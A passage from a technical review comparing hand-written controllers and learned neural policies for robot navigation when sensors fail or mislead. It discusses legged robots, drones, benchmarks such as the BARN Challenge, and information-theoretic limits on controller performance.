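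### How far to trust the fly results

Mahzarnia and Jamshidi trained each network only once. Testing it on 500 layouts measures how well that particular network drives, but not how much the result would change if the network were trained again. Their own copy of Wang and Chen's network gives some idea of that variation. With both cameras off, it succeeded in 53.4% of runs, compared with about 44% for the original. On new textures, it succeeded in 29.2%, compared with about 42%. Training and testing differed in other ways too, so chance isn't the only possible explanation, but both gaps are larger than the fly network's 8-point lead over MobileNet with both cameras off.

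The fly network with lidar also had less training than MobileNet, with 400 rounds of weight updates compared with 1,034. Extra training therefore can't explain the fly network's lead, but MobileNet's longer training on checkerboard surfaces could have made it more dependent on them.

The study also doesn't establish that the fly's wiring made the difference. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared a network based on the fly's visual system with randomly rewired versions. The fly network learned faster at first, but its advantage largely disappeared when all the networks started from the same kind of random weights and each rewired neuron kept its original number of connections. Dhiman's networks judged the direction of a moving edge and trained for at most ten steps, so the result may not carry over to navigation. But SmallWorld is a weaker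 control than Dhiman's because it doesn't copy each fly neuron's number of connections.

All the tests took place in simulation, with one type of robot and a lidar that had no noise or delay. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi also never tested the teacher, VFH\*, with failed sensors, which would have been the most useful comparison between reactive rules and learned policies. VFH\* needs only distances and a goal direction. If it took its distances from the lidar, it would issue the same commands whether the cameras worked or not. It might have beaten all five student policies in the blackout, although the lidar's 32 beams can miss narrow obstacles.

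### The most that any controller could achieve

Some failures are unavoidable because the remaining readings don't contain enough information. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, show how to calculate a performance limit for every controller that uses a given sensor, whether the controller is a hand-written formula or a neural network of any size.

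For a single decision, the limit depends on two quantities. One is q, the success rate of the best fixed move, chosen without looking at the sensor. The other is I, the amount of information that a reading carries about the robot's surroundings, measured in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equal odds. The success rate R of any controller must satisfy

R × log₂(R/q) + (1 − R) × log₂((1 − R)/(1 − q)) ≤ I

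The left side is zero when R equals q and increases as R rises above q, so the more a controller outperforms the best fixed move, the more information it needs.

If an obstacle is equally likely to block the left or right side of a corridor, a robot that always passes on the left succeeds half the time. If the sensor carries 0.2 bits of information about which side is blocked, no controller can succeed more than about 76% of the time. The limit rises to 89% with 0.5 bits and 100% with a full bit. A dead sensor that always returns the same value carries no information, so the limit is 50% and training cannot raise it.

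Majumdar and colleagues applied the method to a robot facing six randomly placed cylinders about a metre away. The robot takes one reading from a depth sensor and picks one of ten paths. Each ray of the sensor has a 5% chance of missing an obstacle, and the measured distances have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. With five rays, the calculation shows with 95% confidence that no controller can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A neural network given 50 rays avoided collisions about 86% of the time. To match that result, the five-ray robot would need a better sensor, because improving its controller would not be enough.

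The limit can't always be reached, partly because the quantity I also includes information irrelevant to the task. Calculating the limit requires an accurate model of the sensor's errors and a short list of possible moves, and takes a lot of computation for long runs. A version of the limit for several successive decisions allows the controller to retain earlier readings.

The idea helps separate a controller's own failures from those caused by missing information. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi didn't calculate a limit for their arena, but it must be at least as high as any success rate a network achieved there. On the new textures, the fly network reached 58.4% with lidar, so the sensors still provided enough information for that success rate. The convolutional networks had much the same inputs and scored zero, so missing information can't explain their failure. With both cameras off, the gap was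 smaller, at 64.6% for the fly network and 44.6% for EfficientNet.

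## Legged and flying robots trained on failed depth sensing

Lidar can miss a glass door, and a robot that navigates by lidar map alone will keep trying to walk through it. *Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training a four-legged robot, ANYmal, to handle invisible obstacles by touch. Its policy uses joint and acceleration measurements as well as a map, so it can detect a collision and steer the robot around the obstacle.

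Jin and colleagues model every perception failure as an obstacle or pit missing from the map. Darkness, rain, fog, glass and image-recognition errors can all cause such omissions. They are easy to simulate because the program can hide an obstacle from the robot's readings while leaving it solid.

### Why a hand-written controller keeps pushing

The hand-written controller in their comparison comes from *An Efficient Locally Reactive Controller for Safe Navigation* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and Fallon, 2022). The controller keeps an 8 × 8 m map around the robot and fills small gaps from neighbouring cells. From this map it calculates the distance to the nearest obstacle, to push the robot away when it gets close, and the shortest free route to the goal, to pull the robot along. Ten times a second, it sets the robot's acceleration from a weighted average of these two terms and a few smaller ones.

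The controller searches the local map for a route, so it falls somewhere between a reactive rule and a classical planner. This search gets it out of many local minima. In a simulated obstacle course, a plain potential field got stuck in a corner in 5 of 10 runs, while the full controller had three minor bumps in total.

The method fails on invisible obstacles because its calculation doesn't use contact. If the map shows floor where there is a pane of glass, the calculation includes no repulsion from the glass, and the shortest route runs straight through it. When the robot walks into the glass, the map doesn't change, so the next command is the same as the last. Unlike in a potential-field trap, the command is still to walk forward, and only the glass holds the robot in place. A better formula wouldn't help if it used the same map.

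### A policy that feels what it hits

Jin and colleagues' navigation policy issues a velocity command ten times a second, and an existing walking policy turns it into leg movements. The navigation policy receives a 3 × 3 m map, 208 terrain heights around the feet, the target's position and the time left. It also receives body readings, including joint angles, the last eight joint torques at 2.5 ms intervals and the last five accelerations at 20 ms intervals. These short histories help because impacts are brief. Jin and colleagues say on their project page that acceleration readings alone detect collisions poorly, even those involving the robot's trunk.

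Training uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward the robot will earn. The real robot doesn't need the critic, so the critic can use information available only in simulation, namely the complete map and the direction of any outside force on the trunk and thighs. The policy gets the map with obstacles missing.

Each network compresses its inputs into an internal summary. Training adds a penalty proportional to

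‖policy's summary − critic's summary‖²

The critic's summary reflects the hidden obstacles, so the policy can lower the penalty by inferring them from other evidence, such as a sudden rise in joint torque. Jin and colleagues call this "implicit state inference". The policy's summary comes from a memory layer, which can retain evidence from earlier collisions.

They considered two more common methods. One trains a teacher with the complete map and then trains the policy to imitate the teacher. But the teacher would walk around every obstacle, while the policy has to touch a hidden one before it can react. The other method trains the policy to redraw the complete map, which is difficult because the robot never touches most of the hidden obstacles and so has no evidence of where they are.

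The reward for reaching the target applies only near the end of a run, so the policy can back away from an obstacle before then without losing reward for progress. Falls and collisions carry penalties throughout. Jin and colleagues hid half the obstacles and pits during training, and varied the size of the simulated trunk so that the robot hit things with different parts of its body.

### Success with hidden obstacles and pits

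The researchers tested 100 simulated robots at a time, each with 18 seconds to reach the target. They also trained a clean version of the policy with the same inputs but no hidden obstacles or pits.

| Success rate in Jin and colleagues' tests | Trained with half hidden | Clean-trained | Hand-written controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, all visible | 93.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Obstacles, half hidden | 92.0% | 54.0% | 61% |
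| Obstacles, all hidden | 84.0% | 33.3% | 53% |
| Pits, all visible | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pits, half hidden | 92.7% | 74.0% | 77% |
| Pits, all hidden | 93.0% | 57.3% | 57% |

Jin and colleagues report a gain of more than 30% over hand-written planners. The gain was 31 percentage points in both tests with hidden obstacles and 36 with all pits hidden, but only about 16 with half the pits hidden. The hand-written controller did best when everything was visible, possibly because its map was larger.

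The clean-trained policy received the same body readings but did worse than the hand-written controller when obstacles were hidden. Its training had given it little incentive to use evidence of a collision. This supports the usual claim about learned policies. But training with hidden obstacles raised the success rate from 33.3% to 84.0% in the hardest obstacle test, with no measurable loss when all obstacles were visible. On visible pits, it lowered the success rate by 1.7 points and added 1.3 seconds, which were small losses compared with those from noise training at Cranfield.

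Jin and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. Removing the summary penalty hurt performance in every test. The body readings generally helped, and the terrain heights helped mainly with pits. Memory made only a slight difference. They explain this by noting that bug algorithms can also get around an obstacle without memory.

That comparison suggests that a hand-written rule for sidestepping after a detected collision might also achieve much of this. The hand-written controller had no contact input, so its failure doesn't show that learning was necessary. Earlier researchers had used body readings to detect collisions and mark transparent obstacles on a planner's map, but Jin and colleagues didn't test such a system. They argue that hand-written reactions would not scale to the variety of possible collisions.

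In the laboratory, the real ANYmal reached its target even though its map showed none of the obstacles. It bumped into them with its trunk, thighs and legs, then stepped around them. It also got out of a hidden pit after one missed step. The hand-written controller always got stuck at invisible obstacles. Jin and colleagues don't give the number of trials, so the demonstrations show that the method can work on a real robot but not how often it does. *PROBE* (2025) goes further by using a robot dog's body readings to estimate the positions and sizes of obstacles the robot can't see.

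### Which robots can afford a collision

A sturdy, slow-moving robot on four legs can usually survive a bump, but humanoid robots fall more easily and may not recover. *VB-Com* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier work on walking with unreliable perception used four-legged robots in low-risk settings, where a late reaction doesn't usually cause a failure.

A fast drone can practise collisions in a simulator, but in the real world its first collision can break a propeller and end the flight. It therefore can't rely on touch to find obstacles, and its second source of information has to work at a distance. Even for ANYmal, touch is acceptable only if the obstacle can also withstand the contact, which rules out a small child or a shelf of glassware.

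### Filling holes in a depth image

Depth cameras often fail on shiny or plain surfaces that an ordinary camera can still see. *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements* (Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone policy that uses a grayscale image to compensate for missing depth.

One network compresses the grayscale and depth images together into 64 numbers, and another is trained to rebuild the depth image from them. During training, the program blanks out square patches of the depth input but scores the result against the complete depth image. If a patch hides the edge of a panel, the grayscale image still shows where the edge runs, and the surrounding depth pixels show how far away the panel is. The network learns to combine the two. Another term in the training score keeps the 64 numbers close to a standard bell-curve distribution,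 which makes the encoding more consistent.

Sawant and colleagues compared two ways of blanking parts of the depth images used for training. The first blanked patches covering 25% to 50% of every image. The second left half the images intact and blanked larger patches, covering 20% to 50%, in the rest. The second method produced smaller errors at every level of damage. With half the depth missing, its average squared error was 0.0080, lower than the first method's 0.0085 on intact images. The intact training images may explain this, although the patch sizes also differed.

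They then trained a flight policy on the 64 numbers, the drone's motion, and the direction and distance to the goal. In some training runs, patches covered half of the depth image. The comparison policy used depth alone, also compressed into 64 numbers, and was trained only on intact images. Each simulated flight lasted up to ten seconds, and any collision counted as a crash.

| Success / crash rate in Sawant and colleagues' tests | Depth only, intact | Depth and grayscale, intact | Depth only, half missing | Depth and grayscale, half missing |
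|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 99.95% / 0.05% | 91.1% / 8.5% | 0.3% / 27.5% | 86.0% / 9.3% |
| 10 obstacles | 91.0% / 5.3% | 78.1% / 19.6% | 0.04% / 41.7% | 68.1% / 30.0% |
| 20 obstacles | 74.8% / 15.7% | 66.9% / 30.2% | 0% / 52.7% | 32.8% / 60.6% |

The depth-only policy's success rate fell from almost 100% to almost zero in a room with nothing to avoid except the walls and floor, even though half the depth pixels were intact and the goal direction was still available. Most of those flights timed out. The network may have treated the patches as nearby obstacles, but Sawant and colleagues didn't investigate the cause.

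The combined policy was far more robust but crashed more often when the depth images were good. Sawant and colleagues attribute the extra crashes to fitting two images into the 64 numbers that the other policy uses for depth alone. Training on damaged images could also have contributed.

Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often depth sensing fails and how much a crash matters. With ten obstacles, the combined policy reaches the goal more often overall than the depth-only policy if more than about 16% of flights have the simulated damage, but it crashes less often overall only if more than 55% do. With 20 obstacles, it crashes more often with or without the damage, because the depth-only policy often stays in the air until time runs out without reaching the goal.

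The two policies differed in inputs and training. Sawant and colleagues didn't test a depth-only policy trained on damaged images, or a combined policy trained only on intact ones, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the grayscale camera.

They also flew a real drone through a corridor 28 m long and 4 m wide, with five or six large panels in the way. They turned off the depth camera's infrared projector, which degraded 25% to 30% of the depth pixels on average and 41% to 61% at peak. The drone reached the goal in all seven reported flights, each with a different arrangement of panels, at an average speed of 1.1 to 1.3 m/s. Seven successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 65%. They made no comparison flights with the depth-only policy or with the projector on.

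The grayscale image stayed clear in every test and throughout training. In a dark or smoky corridor, both images could fail together.

### Readings and commands that come late

An outdated depth reading can mislead a drone even if it was accurate when taken. *LNN-Fly* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a lidar policy to cope with slow sensors and an onboard computer that issues commands at irregular intervals.

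Many networks with memory update it by the same amount at each step, however long the step took. At 4 m/s, a drone moves 13 cm between commands if it receives 30 a second, and 80 cm if it receives five. LNN-Fly includes the elapsed time Δt in its update:

new memory = α × old memory + (1 − α) × ω/(ω + λ) × target

α = exp(−(ω + λ) × Δt)

The network calculates a target from the latest readings and its current memory. The memory moves toward that target at rate ω and fades at rate λ. If ω + λ is 5 per second, the network keeps 85% of its old memory after 1/30 of a second and 37% after a fifth of a second, the same as after six updates of 1/30 of a second each. A version that always assumes 1/30 of a second would keep 85% after a fifth-of-a-second step and rely too heavily on what the lidar detected before the robot moved the last 80 cm.

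The fading rate λ also depends on the readings. In one plotted flight, λ stayed low while the drone rounded a large obstacle and jumped once the drone had passed it. The low rate kept the drone turning the same way around the obstacle.

Huang and colleagues compared LNN-Fly with that fixed-time version, with a standard continuous-time network that also accounts for elapsed time, and with an LSTM, a common type of network with memory. They tested all four in simulation at 4 m/s among obstacles about a metre apart.

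| Successes in 20 runs | LNN-Fly | Fixed-time version | Standard continuous-time network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 commands/s, new scan for each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 commands/s, new scan every fifth | 18 | 19 | 17 | 11 |
| 8 commands/s, new scan every fifth | 13 | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| 5 commands/s, new scan for each | 12 | 5 | 10 | Failed |
| Alternating 30 and 5 commands/s, new scan every third | 14 | 7 | 14 | Failed |

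The second and fourth rows have nearly the same lidar scan rate, at six and five scans a second. LNN-Fly's successes still fell from 18 to 12, so infrequent commands do harm beyond that of old readings. With five commands a second and a new scan only every fifth command, the drone flew 4 m between scans and every method failed.

Using the true elapsed time probably helped, but 12 successes against 5, with 20 runs each, is only borderline evidence. LNN-Fly's advantage over the standard continuous-time network is too small to show that its particular design matters. The timing tests didn't include a hand-written method.

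The real drone completed 20 indoor flights at 2 m/s without a collision, using 10 or 30 commands a second. Huang and colleagues report that success falls at high speed and drops substantially when obstacles move fast, because the policy doesn't predict their motion.

### A second source of information and practice in using it

When the main sensor fails, ANYmal still has touch, Sawant and colleagues' drone has a grayscale camera, and LNN-Fly has a clock. Each of these can raise the highest success rate any controller could achieve under the information limit that Majumdar and colleagues calculated. Training determines how much of that information the policy uses, which is also the idea behind Sensor Dropout.

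The ANYmal tests give the clearest evidence that training on failed depth sensing helps, because the policy trained on clean data had every input and still failed in two-thirds of the runs where all obstacles were hidden. LNN-Fly's fixed-time version gives some evidence that the extra information helps, since it lacked only the true elapsed time.

A newer experiment with a walking robot also suggests that training matters. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher policy that sometimes had to walk without its terrain map, then a student that imitated it using a depth camera. The student also learned a "gate" that blocks the camera input when the image looks unreliable. Under strong image corruption in simulation, the robot crossed 95% to 100% of the test terrain segments with the gate, depending on the type of ground, and 73% to 96% without it. When the teacher had never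 practised without its map, the student had no blind walking to imitate and failed every time.

### Failures absent from training

None of the three main studies reports a controlled test on a type of failure absent from its training. Hiding every obstacle from ANYmal is a more severe version of hiding half. Sawant and colleagues' simulated tests used the same kind of patches as their training, though turning off the real infrared projector produced holes with less regular shapes. LNN-Fly trained with small timing variations around 30 commands a second, so five a second is far outside its training range but still the same kind of problem.

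Jin and colleagues report that their policy can't handle kinds of map noise it hasn't trained on. Training prepared it for obstacles missing from the map, but not for false ones. Because the policy avoids every obstacle on its map, a false one can keep it from reaching the target.

Wang and colleagues trained their gate to reject blank frames, random noise and rectangular patches, then also tested it on stripes and elliptical reflections. It rejected 97% of frames with the familiar faults and 76% of frames with the new ones. The gate's underlying score still separated bad frames from good ones almost perfectly, so a stricter threshold would have caught more of the bad frames, but an engineer would need examples of the new faults to know where to set it. Wang and colleagues don't report how well the robot walked with stripes or ellipses in its images.

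The real robot ran five trials of each fault at each speed. Blank images and random noise, both of which were used in training, caused no failures on flat ground or stairs. Artificial motion blur, which mixed each depth image with earlier ones, caused no failures on flat ground, but on stairs the robot succeeded in only three of five trials at 0.5 m/s and two of five at 1 m/s. A blurred image may be harder to reject than a blank one because it still looks like a staircase, with the steps slightly out of place.

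*REASAN* (2025) adds a learned safety layer to a walking robot. Its training simulator had no small overhanging obstacles, and the robot fell over when a small box on a long rod approached it quickly from behind.

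## Hand-written methods and learned policies compared on the same tasks

A fair comparison between a hand-written method and a learned policy would give both the same task, the same information and similar time to compute. The AutoRL test, in which the policies and the rules used the same noisy lidar data, came fairly close to this. In many other comparisons, the hand-written method has more information than the policy or takes far longer to choose a move, so a difference in results may be weak evidence about the approaches themselves.

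### Crossing a field of rotating hazards

In Iceland and colleagues' benchmark, a simulated robot crosses a field 100 units wide, moving one unit per step. At each step it can go straight or turn 15°, 30° or 45° to either side. Rotating sprinklers stand in the way, each sweeping a wedge 10 to 20 units long, and the robot must stay out of the wedges.

The benchmark has four regimes. The robot's view covers either the whole field or only the area within 20 units. The sprinklers either all turn at 10° per second or change speed at random, between 5° and 15° per second. Iceland and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios in each regime.

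| Hazards and view | Classical planner | Planner's success | Planner's average path | Policy's success | Policy's average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, full view | A\* | 100% | 114 | 85.3% | 135 |
| Predictable, limited view | A\*, replanning | 96.4% | 117 | 81.3% | 136 |
| Random, full view | UCT, 1 s per decision | 75.6% | 199 | 76.3% | 152 |
| Random, limited view | UCT, 1 s per decision | 74.8% | 200 | 75.9% | 150 |

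Both hand-written methods are classical planners rather than reactive rules. A\* searches over combinations of position, heading and time, and ranks partial paths by the steps taken so far plus the straight-line distance to the goal. The learned policy, trained with PPO, receives two pictures of its surroundings at different scales and picks a turn.

With predictable hazards and a full view, A\* and the learned policy had nearly the same information. Every sprinkler turned the same way at the same speed, so a single image was enough, in principle, to predict their motion. The policy still failed in about one scenario in seven. A\* had far more time to compute, averaging 39 seconds before the robot moved, while the policy needed 2.7 milliseconds per step. Greedy best-first search, a quicker planner that considers only the distance left, also reached the goal every time, on paths about as long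 as the policy's.

When the view is limited, the planner stores the sprinklers it finds in its map and replans when a new one blocks the route. The policy has no memory, so it can't account for a sprinkler that has left its field of view. A\*'s longest replanning step in a run averaged 5.7 seconds. A sprinkler turns 57° in that time, but the success rates don't appear to include the effect of this delay.

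Long plans become unreliable because the sprinklers' speed changes at each step by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.5° per second. After 20 steps, a prediction that assumed constant speed would be off by about 25°, enough to misplace the tip of a long wedge by almost 9 units. Iceland and colleagues therefore replaced A\* with UCT, which samples many possible futures. It builds a tree of moves, spends most of its samples on the branches that look best so far, and occasionally tries those it has sampled less. It scores the end of each branch by its distance from the goal.

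UCT's success rate depended heavily on computing time. In full view, it succeeded in 3.9% of scenarios with 2 milliseconds per decision, 14.0% with 10 milliseconds, 52.1% with 100 milliseconds and 75.6% with 1 second. The policy reached 76.3% in under 3 milliseconds. Iceland and colleagues describe the policy as better on success rate, but a lead of about one percentage point over 1,000 scenarios could be due to chance. The policy's advantages in speed and path length are much clearer.

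The planner's result also depended on having each UCT decision cover five steps. With seven possible turns per decision, there are 2,401 sequences of four decisions, and each sequence covers 20 steps. If each decision covered one step, the same number of sequences would reach only four steps ahead. When Iceland and colleagues tested one-step decisions, the planner's success rate fell from 75.6% to 15.6%. A different planner might therefore have beaten the policy, and they list several kinds that they didn't try.

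They conclude that uncertainty about the hazards' motion matters more than a limited view. The policy's results fit this, though the difference is smaller than for the planners. Limiting the view lowered the policy's result by 4.0 points when hazards were predictable, and random motion lowered it by 9.0 points when the view was full. The planners' fall from 100% to about 75% is harder to interpret because the planner changed along with the hazards.

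The robot's readings were free of noise in all four regimes, and the policy was tested only on the kinds of scenarios it had trained on. The benchmark therefore measures how well each method handles moving hazards, but not how either would perform with bad readings. Iceland and colleagues also report only success rates, so we can't tell whether the policy's failures were mostly crashes.

### A robot arm and pillars that grow

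Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a simulated robot arm on obstacles larger than those in training. The arm had to move its tip past two upright pillars to a goal. The pillars had a radius of 3 cm in training and up to 5.5 cm in testing. They stood in the same places in every run, apart from random drift of up to 1.5 cm.

The policies receive the tip's position and velocity and the goal's position, but no information about the pillars. They can still learn roughly where the pillars stand, because the training reward penalises contact. The hand-written controller, a potential-field rule of Khatib's type, receives the exact position and radius of each pillar at every step.

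Hao also used a potential field inside the training reward of one group of policies. If c is the tip's clearance from a pillar in centimetres, the penalty at each step is proportional to

((8 − c) / 8)²

The penalty falls to zero at 8 cm. A second group of policies trained without the penalty and lost reward only for touching a pillar. "Safe success" in the table means reaching the goal without contact.

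| Safe success by pillar radius | 3 cm (training) | 3.5 cm | 4 cm | 5 cm | 5.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-field rule, given the pillars | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Policy with potential field in its reward | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 93.5% | 89.4% |
| Policy without it | 92.5% | 69.3% | 32.9% | 17.2% | 9.5% |

With its repulsion switched on, the hand-written rule never touched a pillar, but it didn't always reach the goal. Local minima probably didn't cause these failures, because the rule still reached only 90% of the goals with the repulsion switched off, and it then hit a pillar every time. The learned policy with the potential field in its reward took a shorter path, 0.57 m compared with the rule's 1.22 to 1.46 m, but collided in 5.3% of runs with the largest pillars.

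Those collisions happened because the policy had no reading of the pillars, so it moved the tip along the same path whatever their size. Its closest approach averaged 4.8 cm from the surface of a pillar with a 3 cm radius. When the radius grew by 2.5 cm, the clearance shrank by the same amount, to 2.3 cm. The rule kept about 4.9 cm throughout because it had the new radius. If it had assumed a radius of 3 cm, it would have kept only about 2.4 cm from the largest pillars, nearly the same as the policy.

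The policies without the potential field passed less than 1 cm from the pillars on average. A reward that penalises only contact is the same at 1 mm of clearance as at 10 cm, and each extra step slightly lowers the total, so training favours a path that almost touches the pillars. At 4 cm the pillars had grown into that path, which explains the seemingly abrupt failure.

Hao raised the contact penalty from 0.2 per step to 5 and then to 10, with surprisingly little effect. With the largest pillars, safe success was 9.5% at the original penalty, 8.8% at 5 and 18.0% at 10. A higher crash penalty could make a policy like those in the Cranfield maze more likely to stop, but it adds no incentive to keep a distance from obstacles if the policy already avoids contact in training.

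Keeping farther from obstacles also has drawbacks. The potential field made the policy's path 19% longer. When Hao doubled the field's weight, the policies almost never collided, even with the largest pillars, but three of the ten trained this way never learned to reach the goal.

To separate the effect of the reward from that of the missing information, Hao retrained both groups of policies with the pillars' positions and clearances among their inputs. The policies with the potential field in their reward now collided in at most 1.2% of runs at any pillar size and reached 95% to 98% of goals, close to the rule's performance with similar information. The policies without it still collided in 83.1% of runs with the largest pillars, because their training had not taught them to use the information they needed to keep clear.

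These results come from one simulated task, in which the arm could pass through a pillar and keep moving. A real collision would have ended the run, so the collision rates can be used to compare the controllers but not to predict how safe a real arm would be.

### Houses with and without depth sensing

An older comparison shows a hand-written system failing with fewer sensors. In *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments*, Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2019) simulated a robot in empty houses, furnished houses and 3D scans of real buildings. The robot always had the distance and direction to its goal, and had 50 seconds to reach it.

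The hand-written system was a chain of programs. One estimated the robot's position from its camera images, another built a map of obstacles, a classical planner found a route, and a simple rule steered the robot along it. The learned policy was a network that predicted how each possible action would change the distance and direction to the goal, and the robot took the action with the best predicted result.

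A successful run scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the robot's actual path, and a failed run scores zero. The table shows averages over the three kinds of building.

| Inputs besides the goal's distance and direction | Hand-written system | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 31.4 |
| Colour images | 6.1 | 44.0 |
| Colour and depth images | 67.9 | 49.1 |

With depth, the hand-written system was clearly better than the learned policy. Its score rose from 65.7 in empty houses to 70.2 in the cluttered scanned buildings, because furniture and other objects gave the position-estimating program more landmarks. The learned policy's score fell from 54.6 to 45.5. Under the learned policy, the robot often got stuck beside an obstacle, while the hand-written system backed out of dead ends. This is the opposite of the usual claim about clutter, but the hand-written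 system did well because of its planner and map, which a reactive rule lacks.

Mishkin and colleagues write that the hand-written system "fails catastrophically" without depth. Its position-estimating program follows distinctive points from one image to the next, and it kept losing them when the robot turned on the spot or faced a blank wall. The program then restarted, which included a slow procedure for working out the scale of the scene, and the robot ran out of time. Driving straight at the goal without images scored more than seven times as high.

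A person steering by small colour images alone scored between 87 and 91 in the same buildings, so the images held enough information to do much better. The hand-written system therefore failed because of how it used them. When a neural network estimated depth from each colour image, the system's average score recovered to about 43, close to the learned policy's 44.

Mishkin and colleagues compared robots built with different sensors, which is easier for a learned policy than losing a sensor halfway through a run, because a policy trained on colour alone can adjust to it. Their policy also had only 5 million training steps, while each of Iceland and colleagues' policies had at least 120 million. Mishkin and colleagues suggest that too little training may explain some of the policy's poor results, so its scores don't reliably show what current learned policies can do with depth. The hand-written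 system's collapse doesn't depend on how well the policy was trained.

### Narrow courses at the BARN Challenge

The BARN Challenge (Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation) is a yearly competition on courses so narrow that the robot has only a few centimetres to spare. Every team programs the same wheeled robot, a Jackal with a 270° lidar. Teams qualify in simulation on 50 courses that the organisers keep secret, and the best then run their programs on real robots, which drive between cardboard boxes.

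*Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' report on the latest competition. Seventeen teams entered the simulated round, and four competed in the finals in Vienna in June 2026. For the second year in a row, every finalist used hand-written methods without machine learning.

The winning team, IN2BOT from the Beijing Institute of Technology, combined a planner with a reactive rule. A\* plans the overall route, and VFH\* picks a direction through the gaps. VFH\* is a descendant of the vector field histogram, and Mahzarnia and Jamshidi also used it to train their networks. Graded rules then slow the robot before sharp turns, and a final check stops it from driving forward if something enters a zone in front of it.

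The 2025 winner also started from the vector field histogram. According to Xiao and colleagues' report on that year, the method still got trapped, oscillated and sometimes failed to stop when a collision was imminent, even after tuning. Koren and Borenstein had described the first two defects in potential fields in 1991. The winning team added an A\*-based search to avoid traps, a filter to smooth the steering, and a zone that makes the robot stop and reverse.

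IN2BOT's results show how much worse a hand-written method can perform in reality than in simulation. In simulation, a run scores zero if it fails and at most 0.5 if it succeeds, and the overall score is the average of ten runs on each of 50 courses. IN2BOT scored 0.4975, so it reached the goal in at least 498 of 500 runs. In the real-world finals, it succeeded in 7 of 15 timed attempts, five on each of three courses. The official result is 7 out of 9 because only the best three attempts per course count. It also took about five times as long as a human driver.

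| Team in the 2026 finals | Official result | All timed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| IN2BOT | 7 of 9 | 7 of 15 |
| EW-Glab | 5 of 9 | 6 of 15 |
| Team Robo | 3 of 9 | 3 of 15 |
| UFAM + INDT | 0 of 9 | 0 of 15 |

Before the timed attempts, each team had to drive every course once without adjusting its software, and only one of these 12 runs succeeded. The teams could predict their robots' commands from the formulas, but they still didn't have settings that worked on a new course. Xiao and colleagues made the 2026 courses harder than before, which explains some of the drop from simulation, and real sensors probably contributed too. In 2025, the organisers thought that lidar noise and a planner that checked too few points might explain why EW-Glab's robot had trouble finding narrow gaps.

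Wireless interference also affected the ranking. EW-Glab couldn't connect to its robot for most of its time on the third course and had no successes, while IN2BOT had no interruptions there and succeeded three times.

Xiao and colleagues argue that hand-written methods suit these courses because they are robust, easy to explain, check and debug, and above all easy for teams to adjust on site. A team has 20 to 25 minutes per course, which is enough to change a safety distance but rarely enough to retrain a network, so the rules favour methods with a few adjustable numbers.

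But the finals can't show that hand-written methods beat learned ones, because no learned policy took part. The team that won in 2024 used a policy trained by imitation. In 2025 it came fourth in simulation with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but missed the finals because of illness. In the 2026 simulation, two learned baselines supplied by the organisers ranked above the organisers' versions of the dynamic window approach.

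More recent learned policies do fairly well on the 300 public simulated courses. *CeDR-Nav* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded on 86.33% of them and collided on 3.00%, compared with 84.00% and 6.67% for an earlier learned method. Getting stuck or running out of time, a failure usually attributed to reactive rules, accounted for the remaining 10.67% of the new policy's runs, more than three times its collision rate.

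The policy scored 0.4313, lower than IN2BOT, but the two drove different courses, and the policy navigates without a map while IN2BOT follows a route from A\*. *Local-Minimum Escaper* (2026) notes that some BARN courses contain traps, which give methods with a global planner an advantage over methods without a map.

### Which comparisons bear on the trade-off

In Hao's main comparison, the rule stayed safe as the pillars grew and the policies did not, but only the rule was given the pillars' size. When the policies were also given the size, the better-trained ones came within about one percentage point of the rule's collision rate. The policies that still failed were trained with a reward that gave no incentive to keep a distance from the pillars, so their failures come from a fault in the training objective rather than from a trade-off between adaptability and safety.

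The BARN winners' lead over policies without a map can't be attributed to the difference between rules and networks either, because the winners had a planned route and an engineer who adjusted the settings between attempts. The 11 failures in 12 runs without such adjustments are evidence against the idea that hand-written methods are reliable in every environment.

Iceland and colleagues' benchmark better supports part of the claim. When hazards were predictable and the planner and the policy had nearly equal information, the planner performed perfectly but the policy did not. When hazards were random, the policy matched a planner that had several hundred times as long to compute. But they trained a separate copy of the policy for each kind of hazard and never tested a copy on hazards it hadn't trained for, so the results don't show any single controller becoming more adaptable and less safe.

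Mishkin and colleagues gave the hand-written and learned systems the same images, and removing depth hurt the hand-written system far more. The learned policies also did better in the AutoRL test, which applied the same lidar noise to every controller. These results show that hand-written methods can fail abruptly on poor readings even when a learned policy can still use them. However, both sets of policies had trained with the kind of input used in their tests, so neither result shows how a policy copes with an unfamiliar fault.

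## Adding a safety layer or a failure detector to a learned policy

A learned policy may mishandle a fault that wasn't in its training, so engineers often add a safety layer or a failure detector. A safety layer checks or changes the policy's commands before the robot carries them out. A failure detector raises an alarm when the policy's input or behaviour looks unfamiliar. Both kinds of component can reduce failures in tests, but most rely on the same sensors as the policy, so they may help least when a sensor fails.

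### A learned correction to a reactive rule

In the Residual Reactive Navigation system that Rana and colleagues built in 2019, a neural network corrects the commands of a potential-field rule. The rule uses the laser scan and the goal's direction to compute a turning rate and a forward speed between 0 and 1 m/s. The network receives this command, the scan condensed to 15 distances, the goal's direction and distance, and the robot's last velocities. It outputs corrections to the speed and turning rate, and the robot carries out the sum of the command and the corrections. Each correction can be as large as the rule's own command, so the network can cancel the rule completely.

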